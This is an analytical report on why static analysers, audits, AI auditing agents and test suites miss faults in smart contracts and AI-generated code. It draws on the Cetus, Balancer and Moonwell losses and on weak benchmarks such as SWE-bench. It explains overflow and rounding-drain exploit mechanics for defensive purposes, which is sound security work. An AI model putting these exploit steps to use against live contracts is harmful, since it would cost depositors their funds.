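| Interference between multi-step procedures | 22 | 2 |
| Specific to one contract | 44 | 5 |

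The 79.5 per cent figure probably overstates the share of all programming faults that analysers cannot detect. Many teams run an analyser during development and fix what it finds, so those faults never reach a contest. The share could also fall as tools improve. Zhang and colleagues believe that about 60 per cent of the undetectable faults follow general patterns that future tools could check for. The rest are wrong formulas and faults specific to one contract.

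Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, ran five tools (Slither, Mythril, Oyente, a fuzzer and a style checker) on the contracts involved in 127 attacks, which had caused $2.3 billion in losses. Only 32 of the attacks used a type of fault that any of the tools covered, and the tools found the fault in 11 of these. Those 11 made up about 9 per cent of the attacks and 6 per cent of the losses.

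The five tools detected only 11 attacks, all of them among the 13 reentrancy attacks in the data. Slither found all 11, Mythril found one, and the other three tools found none. The most common causes of attacks were missing logic or checks (42 attacks) and manipulation of a price oracle (29), and none of the tools covered either. Four of the five tools covered integer overflow, which caused none of the attacks.

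These results have a similar bias to the contest data. If a tool finds a fault and the developer fixes it before launch, the fault is never attacked, so the dataset omits the tool's success. The study therefore shows how little the tools would have helped contracts that were attacked, but not how many attacks they had already prevented.

Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools which check properties written by a person, such as some fuzzers and provers, could have prevented 47 of the attacks. They estimate that these and the automatic tools together could have prevented 75, or 59 per cent. That total appears to include all 32 attacks within the automatic tools' scope, although the tools detected only 11 of them. Counting only those 11 would lower the total to at most 58, or 46 per cent, and even that assumes someone would have written the right properties in advance.

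### Have newer tools closed the gap?

Some newer evaluations do not test whether static analysers now find logic faults. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026) compares six analysers on 653 real contracts labelled by hand, but the faults are reentrancy, overflow and unwanted self-destruction. The tools were built to find all three, so this is a fairer test of them.

Language models are more promising because they can use names, comments and documentation to infer what a contract is for. *LogicScan* (2026) collects the rules that mature, widely used contracts have in common, translates them into a structured notation, and checks whether a new contract enforces them. If most lending contracts block withdrawals that would leave a loan without enough collateral, a new one that lacks this check is suspicious. Because the approach uses common practice in place of the missing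 specification, it should work best for familiar designs and could raise false alarms about deliberate departures from them.

Tests on simple examples can also overstate how well language models detect vulnerabilities. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* (2025) finds that ChatGPT-4o was substantially less effective on 400 real contracts than on curated ones, and cites the same pattern for conventional tools.

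Agents can go further by exploring a whole project. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes EVMBench, which tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit 120 faults from 40 Code4rena projects. The benchmark's developers tried 14 set-ups with eight models and concluded that finding the fault was the main obstacle. The detection score counts the known faults an agent reports, but not the false alarms an auditor would have to read. These results are from early 2026, and newer models may well do better.

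### What scans find in LLM-written code

*Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) generated 1,033 contracts with three models and scanned them with Slither. It counted a contract as vulnerable if it had at least one finding of low, medium or high severity. The findings per 1,000 lines in the table are calculated from the paper's published totals.

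| Model | Vulnerable contracts | Average length in lines | Findings per 1,000 lines | High-severity findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 33 | 19.8 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 53.2% | 59 | 13.8 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 75% | 222 | 8.1 | 16 |

Claude has the worst overall figure, but it also wrote by far the longest contracts, which gave more room for findings. It had the fewest findings per line and the fewest high-severity findings. Across all three models, 80 per cent of findings were low severity and 7 per cent were high severity.

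The prompts probably raised the rates. Do and colleagues took the prompts from 52 contracts chosen because they were vulnerable, and at least one prompt requires the fault itself. The original contract in that case sends refunds to a list of addresses and reverts if any payment fails, so one recipient who refuses the money can block everyone else's refund. The prompt requires the new contract to revert if any refund fails, so a model that follows it reproduces the weakness.

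The study also doesn't compare the generated contracts with human-written ones under the same definition, so it cannot show that models write less secure code than people do. Reentrancy remained common in the generated code, with 257 findings. Vella and colleagues also found it common when they used Mythril on contracts by GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder, where it made up 117 of 194 findings. Do and colleagues acknowledge that Slither cannot detect complex, market-based faults, so their rates leave out most faults in economic logic.

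The largest comparison for general software is in the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, a company that sells security analysis. It found that nearly all the code that current models generate is syntactically correct, but only 56 per cent passes the security check, compared with 55 per cent in the first report. GPT-5.5, the best of the latest models, reached 68 per cent.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) uses 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses. In each task, a model fills in the missing part of a function that a programmer could write safely or unsafely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own static analyser then checks the code for that task's weakness.

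| Weakness | Share of code that passes (2026) |
|---|---|
| Outdated or weak encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection (input that changes a database query) | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (input that runs as code in a visitor's browser) | 15% |
| Log injection (input that forges entries in a log) | 12% |

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which weaknesses the test includes. With only the first two, it would be about 85 per cent, and with only the last two, about 14 per cent. For the last two, the right code also depends on whether another part of the program has already cleaned the input, which a model cannot tell from one function. The test covers models without tools or review, so a coding agent that scans and revises its work could do better.

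Veracode does not test whether the code performs its task. A function that never runs the database query would pass the SQL injection check, although the company found such cases extremely rare in a small manual sample. The 56 per cent figure measures how often models avoid four known mistakes, not the share of programs that are secure or correct.

### What a clean report means

If an analyser detects a type of fault well, a clean report is some evidence that the program doesn't have that fault. Slither, for example, found 11 of the 13 reentrancy faults in the attack data.

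A clean report from a static analyser is weak evidence that a contract is safe. Suppose 20 out of 100 contracts each contain one exploitable fault, and an analyser finds a fifth of these faults, roughly the share that Zhang and colleagues considered detectable by any tool. It flags 4 contracts. Even if it raises no false alarms, 16 of the 96 contracts with clean reports are faulty, so a clean report lowers the probability of a fault only from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent.

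Warnings are also hard to interpret. *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts* cites a 2020 experiment in which nine tools together flagged 97 per cent of 47,000 contracts. *Why smart contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploited* examined 4,364 contracts that detectors had reported as vulnerable and judged 75 per cent of them unexploitable. Developers who face this many false alarms may start dismissing warnings unread, including the few that matter.

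## Why have audited contracts still lost money?

Projects that hold a lot of money usually pay for an audit as well as running static analysers. Security specialists read the code and look for ways to abuse it, so they can find faults that depend on what the contract is for. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) of OpenZeppelin, which sells audits, write that their firm has found over 700 critical and high-severity faults before launch. Yet in 2025 attackers took more than $100 million from each of two exchanges, Cetus and Balancer, whose code several firms had audited.

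### What an audit certifies

According to *Smart Contract Audits* by the security firm Dedaub, at least two of its senior researchers read every line of code within an agreed scope. The scope is a list of files at a particular commit, a saved version of the code with its own identifier.

Audits are also limited in time. For an audit of the lending protocol Moonwell in 2023, Halborn assigned one full-time engineer for four weeks. The scope included Moonwell's price-oracle contracts but excluded financial attacks and later changes to the code. Halborn began and finished an audit of another Moonwell contract on 11 December 2025. According to the summary of that audit, "100% of all reported findings have been addressed". The developers fixed three of the four findings and only acknowledged the other. The percentage doesn't count any faults that the auditors missed.

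An audit report therefore shows what particular people found when they examined particular files for a limited time. It doesn't certify that the code is free of faults, as auditors usually point out. The disclaimer to HackenProof's *Overlayer 2026* (2026) gives no warranty on the security of the code and recommends several independent audits and a public bug bounty, a standing reward for outsiders who report faults.

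The word "audited" also has no uniform meaning. *Do We Agree on What an "Audit" Is?* compares 160 reports from 26 leading firms and finds that they differ widely in how they define the scope, label severity and verify fixes. Anyone relying on a report has to check that the auditors read the deployed version of the code and that the scope included the calculations that matter.

### Cetus: an overflow check with the wrong limit

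On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, according to BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026). Users of Cetus can deposit tokens for others to trade against. They choose a price range and the size of their position, known as its liquidity, and the contract calculates how many tokens they must pay:

tokens = liquidity × (b − a) × 2^64 ÷ (a × b),

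where a and b are the square roots of the lowest and highest prices in the range, stored as large whole numbers.

Cetus's contract multiplies a number by 2^64 by shifting it 64 binary places to the left. Its language, Move, stops a call if an ordinary multiplication overflows but, like Solidity, lets a shift silently drop any digits that don't fit. The developers therefore added a check before the shift, but gave it the wrong limit.

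A calculator that keeps only the last four digits of a whole number shows the effect. Multiplying any four-digit number by 10 gives a five-digit result, so the calculator loses the first digit. A correct check would therefore reject every number from 1,000 upwards, but the equivalent of Cetus's check rejects only numbers above 9,000.

| Number | Correct product | Digits kept | Correct check | Faulty check |
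|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 9,990 | 9,990 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1,003 | 10,030 | 30 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 9,500 | 95,000 | 5,000 | Refuses | Refuses |

Suppose the contract then divides by 50 and rounds up. For the number 1,003, the user should pay 10,030 ÷ 50, which rounds up to 201 tokens. The calculator instead computes 30 ÷ 50 and charges 1 token.

Cetus used 256-bit numbers, so the check should have rejected any number of 2^192 or more. It rejected only those above 2^256 − 2^192, so it missed all but about one in 2^64 of the numbers that overflow. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) reconstructs one of the attack transactions. The attacker chose a liquidity of about 10^34, which made the number to be shifted slightly larger than 2^192, and the shift then removed almost all of it. As a result, the contract charged 1 unit of the token instead of the roughly 3 × 10^25 that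 its formula gives. The attacker then closed the position in several steps and received other users' tokens.

The faulty check originated in an earlier audit. In early 2023, the firm OtterSec examined a version of Cetus for another blockchain, Aptos, and warned that nothing checked the number before the shift. The developers added a working check. A few months later they moved the code to Sui, where large integers work differently, and the new version of the check had the wrong limit. OtterSec and another firm, MoveBit, audited the Sui version without noticing the error. Zellic's *CetusProtocol* records a further audit that ended on 8 April 2025, six weeks before the attack, and produced only informational findings. Dedaub thinks the calculation library may have been outside that audit's scope.

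Cetus traced the flaw to this open-source library. Verichains' *Multiple Sui Projects Previously Exposed to Critical Math Bug* identifies other projects that contained the same function, including one that never called it. Wide use probably made the library look safer than it was. Cetus said that repeated audits and the library's successful use by others "gave us a sense that we had done enough", according to a statement quoted in Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*. About $162 million of the stolen money was still frozen on Sui four days after the attack.

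### Balancer: rounding losses in a nearly empty pool

Balancer is an exchange where people trade against shared pools of tokens. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained pools meant for tokens of similar value, such as ether and staked ether (a token that represents ether earning rewards). BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, including those from copies of Balancer run by other projects, with about $45 million recovered.

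When a trader asked for a fixed amount of staked ether, the pool converted that amount into ether at the current exchange rate, rounded the result down, and used it to calculate the payment. The rounding made the payment slightly too low. Brener and colleagues give about 1.058 as a typical exchange rate from the attack.

| Units requested | Value at the exchange rate | Value the pool used | Share lost |
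|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.988 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

The loss is always less than the token's smallest unit, which is far too little to matter in an ordinary swap. The attackers had to empty the pool almost completely before the loss mattered.

Balancer lets a trader combine many swaps in one batch and settle the balance at the end. A trader can therefore spend pool shares they don't own, as long as they return them before the batch ends. The security firm Certora explains in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) how the attackers used borrowed shares to take out most of the tokens, and then made the shares cheap enough to buy back at a profit. The numbers below are a simplified example that ignores fees and the pool's pricing curve.

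| Step | Units in the pool | Shares counted | Units per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Attacker exchanges 999,900 borrowed shares for tokens | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Many tiny swaps extract 50 units through rounding | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Attacker buys 999,900 shares and returns them | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

The attacker receives 999,900 units in the second row and 50 in the third, then pays 499,950 for the shares. The profit is 500,000 units, even though rounding extracted only 50. The price of every share depends on the small remainder in the pool, so halving the remainder halves what the attacker must repay. In the real attack, many of the tiny swaps requested 17 units from a balance of 18.

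Four firms had examined parts of this version of Balancer. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), together with the accounts from OpenZeppelin and Certora, gives this history:

- **February to March 2021.** OpenZeppelin audited the first pools. They already rounded down, but they only adjusted for the number of decimal places, which left no remainder to lose. A comment in the code warned that rounding errors could appear if another contract changed this adjustment.
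- **April 2021.** Trail of Bits found similar rounding faults with its fuzzer, Echidna, and wrote guidance on them.
- **July to September 2021.** Balancer's developers added exchange rates to the adjustment in several new types of pool. OpenZeppelin carried out a second audit during this period, but its scope was limited to changes in an older type.
- **October 2021.** Trail of Bits noticed the rounding in one of the new types and couldn't establish whether anyone could exploit it. It reported the problem with "undetermined severity" and recommended thorough fuzzing.
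- **2022.** Certora proved two properties of the stable pools, including that nobody could create shares without adding assets. Neither property limited what a series of swaps could extract. In September, Trail of Bits reviewed the type of pool that attackers later drained, but the scope excluded the library that did the calculations.

All three firms have an interest in explaining why their work did not prevent the theft, but they agree on the cause. The rounding rule became dangerous when the developers added exchange rates, so the first auditors could not have reported an exploitable fault in these pools. Later auditors could have reported one, and Trail of Bits came close to doing so.

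Audits also go out of date even when the code stays the same, because attackers learn new methods. Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 the industry worried more about stolen keys and missing access controls than about rounding. Attackers then used a rounding fault to empty Hundred Finance in 2023, and the same fault led to one of the largest thefts of 2024, at Sonne Finance. In 2021, Trail of Bits rated the arithmetic of one group of Balancer's pools "Moderate". It now gives a "Weak" rating to any project without a comprehensive rounding strategy.

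AI may shorten an audit's useful life further, since a model can search old contracts cheaply. Gizmodo reports a warning from OpenZeppelin's co-founder Manuel Aráoz about the safety of DeFi, and connects it with Anthropic's Mythos model, which has found critical faults in software used for decades. Auditors working several years ago were limited to the methods of the time, and a fault they missed may now be much easier to find.

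### Moonwell: a ratio in place of a price

Moonwell lost about $1.78 million on 15 February 2026 because of a wrong setting. Its users can borrow against cbETH, a form of staked ether that was worth about 1.12 ether, or $2,200. To get the dollar price of cbETH, a contract has to multiply that exchange ratio by the dollar price of ether. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) traces the loss to a configuration file that selected the data source for the ratio alone, so Moonwell priced cbETH at about $1.12.

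Liquidators repay a borrower's loan in return for the collateral. If a borrower owed $1,000 against one cbETH, a liquidator could repay about $1 and take the token, which was worth $2,200. The borrower would still owe $999 with no collateral behind it, which is known as bad debt. Automated traders seized 1,096 cbETH this way.

Other users borrowed cbETH at the false price. With an 80 per cent borrowing limit, $100 of other collateral would secure a loan of 71 cbETH, worth over $150,000. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account, lists about $1.03 million of the bad debt as owed in cbETH. If most of that came from these borrowers, they caused more of the bad debt than the liquidators did.

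A monitoring firm noticed the error within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit for cbETH almost to zero, but liquidations continued. According to Moonwell's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that took five days in total. Nobody could bypass them, so a delay meant to protect users kept the wrong price in place.

The incident became known as a failure of AI-written code because a commit in the change credited Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), itself an AI-generated summary, attributes faulty price-oracle code partly to Claude. Rekt lists Claude's contributions as better handling of signed numbers, a way to avoid deploying the same price oracle twice, the removal of an unused import, and a test that prices are above zero. Rekt also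 concludes that the AI made the error, but none of these changes selects the data source for cbETH. The published accounts don't establish whether Claude or the human developer chose it.

Several reviews of Moonwell's change failed. GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, examined all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers approved the change, and Moonwell's token holders cast 99.1 per cent of their votes in favour. The new test passed because it checked that the value was above zero, and the value was 1.12. The code also compiled, since the address of a data source has the same type whether the source reports a ratio or a price.

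An earlier Moonwell proposal said Halborn had extensively audited the design of the price-oracle contracts. An audit of the design would not have covered the new settings, and the accounts of the February loss mention no outside audit of them. Moonwell had also had a warning in November 2025. After the Balancer attack disrupted the market for another token, a price oracle valued one unit of that token at about 1.65 million ether, and Moonwell was left with $3.7 million of bad debt. Halborn said at the time that the protocol had no guardrails to identify unrealistic prices.

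It is hard to say how many other losses in 2026 came from AI-written contract code. Moonwell is the clearest documented case here, and even its link to Claude's code is uncertain. Incident reports usually describe a contract's flaw but not how the developers wrote the code, and a model's contribution may go unrecorded if nobody credits it.

A smaller theft from the same week shows how hard it is to tell whether a model wrote the faulty code. PearlDriver, a blockchain game, sold tokens through a function that multiplied the amount by the price inside an `unchecked` block. The attacker requested so many tokens that the product wrapped around to a small number, paid about half a cent for 7 × 10^58 of them, and sold some for $7,800. The attacker then did the same with four other tokens, taking about $40,300 in total. BlockSec doesn't identify the author of the block, which a model or a person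 could easily have written.

### How do AI auditors compare with human ones?

AI agents now do part of an auditor's work for very little money. *AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) reports a test that compared agents with Dedaub's auditors. Dedaub took eight projects it had already audited, gave the agents the same code without the reports, and counted how many of the auditors' serious findings they reproduced. Each original audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days.

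| Severity | Faults in Dedaub's reports | Found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |
| All serious faults | 61 | 32 |

These totals combine the findings of every agent, so a single agent would do worse. The six Solidity projects had 22 serious faults. All the agents together found 73 per cent of them, while the median set-up found 45 per cent, up from 23 per cent four months earlier.

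Mansouri concludes that agents catch the obvious faults and miss subtle ones in business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. The table fits this, but one project strongly affects the results. A contract system in Move had 28 of the 61 serious faults, and the agents found only 9 of those. In the other projects, they found 23 of 33, or 70 per cent. If most of the Move project's faults were of medium severity, the low score for medium faults may partly reflect the models' weaker knowledge of Move. A breakdown by both language and severity would show whether it does.

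The agents also found 16 serious faults that the auditors had missed, 2 of high and 14 of medium severity. That brings the known total to 77, of which the auditors had found 61 and the agents 48. The agents found 32 of the auditors' 61 faults, or about 52 per cent. If they found the same share of all serious faults, their 48 imply a total of roughly 92, of which both groups missed about 15. The number missed is probably higher, because faults that are easy for a person to notice are often easy for a model too.

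Cost varied more than accuracy. A single prompt to a leading model cost roughly $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code, while the most elaborate system, which mapped each project, searched it in parallel and tried to prove its findings, cost about $756. The best purpose-built agent found 60 per cent of the serious faults in the six Solidity projects, compared with 45 per cent for a plain model. Dedaub reran its most elaborate system on only four of the six, so that system's results are less certain.

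Dedaub sells audits, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI cannot replace them. It also chose the projects and ran each agent only once. But it published 16 serious faults that its own staff had missed, which makes the comparison more credible. The original audits date from before Dedaub's auditors used AI, so the test is weak evidence about current practice. The security firm zkSecurity says nearly every auditor now uses AI to understand code and detect faults.

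BlockSec had earlier tested agents on real attacks. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, detected 13 of 20 faults. Nearly all the agents caught six of the faults, which involved familiar patterns such as an unchecked multiplication, but none caught four others. Both tests support using agents as an inexpensive extra review, but when an agent finds nothing, there is still a considerable chance of a serious fault.

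### Which checks would have exposed the faults?

The three incidents involve different kinds of error. Cetus's developers had a sound plan to refuse numbers that would overflow, but their code didn't carry it out. Balancer's code did what its developers intended, but the rounding rule was unsafe for the new pools. Moonwell's loss came from a wrong value in a configuration file.

| Incident | Kind of error | Check | What the tester must know |
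|---|---|---|---|
| Cetus | Code | The overflow check refuses 2^192 | What the function is meant to do |
| Balancer | Design | No series of swaps lowers the value of a pool share | What the pool owes its depositors |
| Moonwell | Configuration | The new dollar price is close to the market price | What the asset is worth |

A one-line test would have exposed the Cetus bug. A random 256-bit number would almost certainly have exposed it too, if the tester had shifted the number left and then back and required the check to reject it unless the original number returned. Testing the whole exchange with ordinary deposits would have been less useful, because their numbers stay far below the limit. Dedaub advises developers to test overflow checks with values that overflow and to have someone independent examine important fixes. An analysis by the security firm SlowMist, reposted by ChainCatcher,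 shows that the fix was just as short as the test. Cetus changed the limit to 2^192 and made the check reject that number as well.

Balancer's auditor needed an independent statement of what the pool must never do. Comparing the code with its documentation wouldn't have been enough, because the comment beside the rounding rule describes the same behaviour as the code. Certora has since proposed the rule in the table and a similar one, that swapping one token for another and back must never leave the trader with more than before. In the simplified example above, the value of a share falls from 1 to 0.5, which breaks the rule in the table before the attacker returns the borrowed shares.

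The rule helps only if the tests include nearly empty pools. In a full pool the error is less than one unit, and Trail of Bits notes that a loss this small may not look significant when a fuzzer first reports it. A tester could easily dismiss it or allow a small tolerance that hides it. Testers would judge the danger better if they measured the loss as a share of the pool's value and searched for balances that increase that share.

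Catching Moonwell's error required a check on live data. The developers could have run the proposed change on a copy of the blockchain and compared every asset's price before and after, which is a form of differential testing. The change was supposed to replace the contracts around the price feeds without changing the prices, but the test would have shown the reported price of cbETH falling by 99.9 per cent. Protos quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy as saying that an automated integration test catches such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and that Claude can write the test.

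Teams also need to repeat these checks whenever the code or settings change. Brener and colleagues recommend keeping at least one auditor involved throughout the project, which would also bring their firm more work. Automated checks are a cheaper complement. Balancer's developers could have run the share-value test on each new type of pool in 2021, and Moonwell could have required a price comparison for every proposal that involves a price oracle.

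A contract can also check prices after deployment, for example by refusing to liquidate loans when a price has fallen by more than half since the last update. That would have stopped the seizures at Moonwell. But it would also block liquidations during a genuine crash, when a lender most needs them, so the developers would have to decide which loss they would rather risk.

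## How much does a passing test suite show?

Moonwell's developers had tested their price oracle, but the test only required a price above zero, so it passed when the price of cbETH was too low by a factor of about 2,000. A passing test shows that a program gave an acceptable result for one input in one state. How much a whole suite shows depends on which cases it includes and how closely it checks the results.

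### Coverage

Coverage measures how much of a program runs during its tests. Suppose a vault's withdrawal function begins with the following guard, and a user has a balance of 100:

```solidity
require(!paused && balances[msg.sender] >= amount);
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that run at least once. A single successful withdrawal runs this line and everything after it, which gives 100 per cent. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur, so the tests also need a call that fails the guard. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. The aviation standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

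| Test | Vault running | Balance sufficient | Result | Coverage now complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 50 | Yes | Yes | Succeeds | Statement |
| Request 50 while paused | No | Yes | Reverts | Branch |
| Request 150 | Yes | No | Reverts | MC/DC |

Without the last test, a broken balance check could go undetected despite full branch coverage. MC/DC also needs far fewer tests than trying every combination. A guard with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC but has 1,024 combinations.

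However, coverage cannot show that a guard is missing. If a model leaves out the balance check, the line becomes `require(!paused)`, and the first two tests are enough for full MC/DC because only one condition remains. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks the result. A test that calls `withdraw` adds the same coverage whether or not it checks the resulting balance.

### Mutation testing and a rounding error

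The following function calculates how many shares a user must give up to withdraw a given amount. Adding `totalUnits - 1` before the division rounds the result up, which is correct for a withdrawal.

```solidity
function sharesFor(uint256 amount) public view returns (uint256) {
    require(amount <= totalUnits);
    return (amount * totalShares + totalUnits - 1) / totalUnits;
}
```

As in the earlier rounding example, the vault holds 1,000 units against 100 shares. One test withdraws 50 units and checks that the user gives up 5 shares. Another requests 2,000 units and checks that the call reverts. Together they achieve full statement and branch coverage. Both would still pass if the function rounded down, because 50 units are worth exactly 5 shares, but a user could then withdraw 9 units without giving up any shares.

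Mutation testing can expose this gap. A tool makes small changes to the program, each of which produces a faulty version called a mutant, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is

mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it.

| Change to `sharesFor` | Two original tests | With tests for 9 and 1,000 units |
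|---|---|---|
| Delete the `require` line | Killed | Killed |
| Replace `*` with `+` | Killed | Killed |
| Replace `<=` with `<` | Survives | Killed |
| Delete `+ totalUnits - 1` | Survives | Killed |

The original tests score 50 per cent. A test that withdraws all 1,000 units kills the third mutant, and one that expects 9 units to cost 1 share kills the fourth.

A high mutation score still doesn't show that the expected results are right. If a model writes a version that rounds down and then derives tests from its own code, the tests will expect 9 units to cost 0 shares. They would then kill the mutant that rounds correctly, which would raise the mutation score. Someone has to work out the expected results from the vault's purpose.

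### Inputs that a program should refuse

Weak tests were already a problem in early benchmarks for generated code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generated tests to make HumanEval's test suite about 80 times larger and compared each program's output with a reference solution's. Its developers wrote down each function's preconditions, such as `n > 0`, and discarded any input that broke them.

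This is reasonable for a Python function that only trusted code will call. But anyone can call a public function on a blockchain with any argument, so the function must reject bad inputs.

Lim and colleagues measured what such tests miss with ContractEval, a benchmark of 364 tasks built on EvalPlus's versions of two Python benchmarks. The contracts are preconditions, and a language model and a constraint solver together generated inputs that violate them. With ordinary prompts, five open-source models had a Pass@1 of 75 to 82 per cent, but none of their code enforced the preconditions. When the prompts stated the preconditions explicitly, 23 to 41 per cent of the code enforced them.

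The figure of zero is partly due to the original task descriptions, which often leave preconditions unstated. It is more worrying that the models usually failed to enforce preconditions even when the prompts stated them explicitly. Leading closed models might do better.

### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for repairing software, contains 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the developers' own fix. Most published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked for OpenAI in 2024.

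Wang and colleagues noticed that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for the fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the patches that had passed failed.

Other wrong patches pass even the full set. In one task, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly rejects ordinary points in a plane as having imaginary coordinates, but only when automatic evaluation is off. The developers corrected the check, while the generated patch skips it whenever evaluation is off. Both remove the false error, but the generated patch also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues estimate that weak tests raised the reported scores by about 6 percentage points.

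In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect by combining coverage with mutation testing. They identified the code that each fix affects and had a language model write tests for any affected lines that the existing tests missed. They then had a model produce plausible but wrong versions of the fix, and added tests to reject those that still passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 per cent) of the 11,041 passing patches by the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, moving it to fifth place.

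Some of these rejections are debatable. In the paper's main example, 25 patches fail because they don't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone supplies the password as a number. The developers' fix does the conversion, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't require it. Language models also decided by majority vote which mutants were truly wrong. The 19.78 per cent figure is therefore more reliable as evidence that the original tests were weak than as a precise error rate.

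Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reject even more patches. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches blind. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR had already adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, since the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches that the projects had merged. Their reasons for rejection included poor style as well as faulty behaviour, so the figure is not an error rate. The models also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would.

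### Correct code that fails

Tests can also fail code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of these tasks.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. For example, one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the description covered. For example, one description covers a single fault in a function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

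About 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

Some models could pass the flawed tasks because the answers were in their training data. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from later versions of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with harder tasks.

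It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict and others too lenient.

An independent review of 100 tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had already reported similar faults. In one project, the operator for "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of". The benchmark copied the test that went with the faulty code, so a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

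These errors push scores in opposite directions, so a benchmark's average could be roughly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. But an accurate average doesn't help a developer decide whether to use one particular program.

### Security patches that stop only the known attack

A security patch can stop a known attack by blocking one route to a fault while leaving others open, so repeating the attack and seeing it fail is not enough to show that the fault is fixed.

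1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises an experiment with six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including ones in the Linux kernel and Chrome. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 of them because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
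|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without other material changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open, introduced a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile. For example, in Spring AI, a toolkit for AI applications, attackers could send text to a component that runs it as code. The models often neutralised certain characters in the text, which stops the known attack. They should have replaced the component with a restricted one.

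The models' results also depended heavily on what the prompt told them about the fault. The share of clean fixes fell to 15 per cent when the guidance was wrong. For correct guidance, 1Password's summary, updated in October, gives 31 per cent, whereas TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reported 65 per cent in August. These two figures may cover different sets of prompts, so the benefit of good guidance is unclear.

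The grading is a more serious problem. According to a hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), the full paper says that the two models graded the patches themselves and agreed with human reviewers only 65.9 per cent of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, the graders judged patches against the maintainers' first fix, which contained an error that the maintainers soon corrected. The models repeated this error in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in 24. By the post's own account, the researchers published these flaws, which weakens its charge of deliberate deception. But the flaws make the percentages unreliable, and the Linux example suggests that the true share of clean fixes could be lower than 26 per cent.
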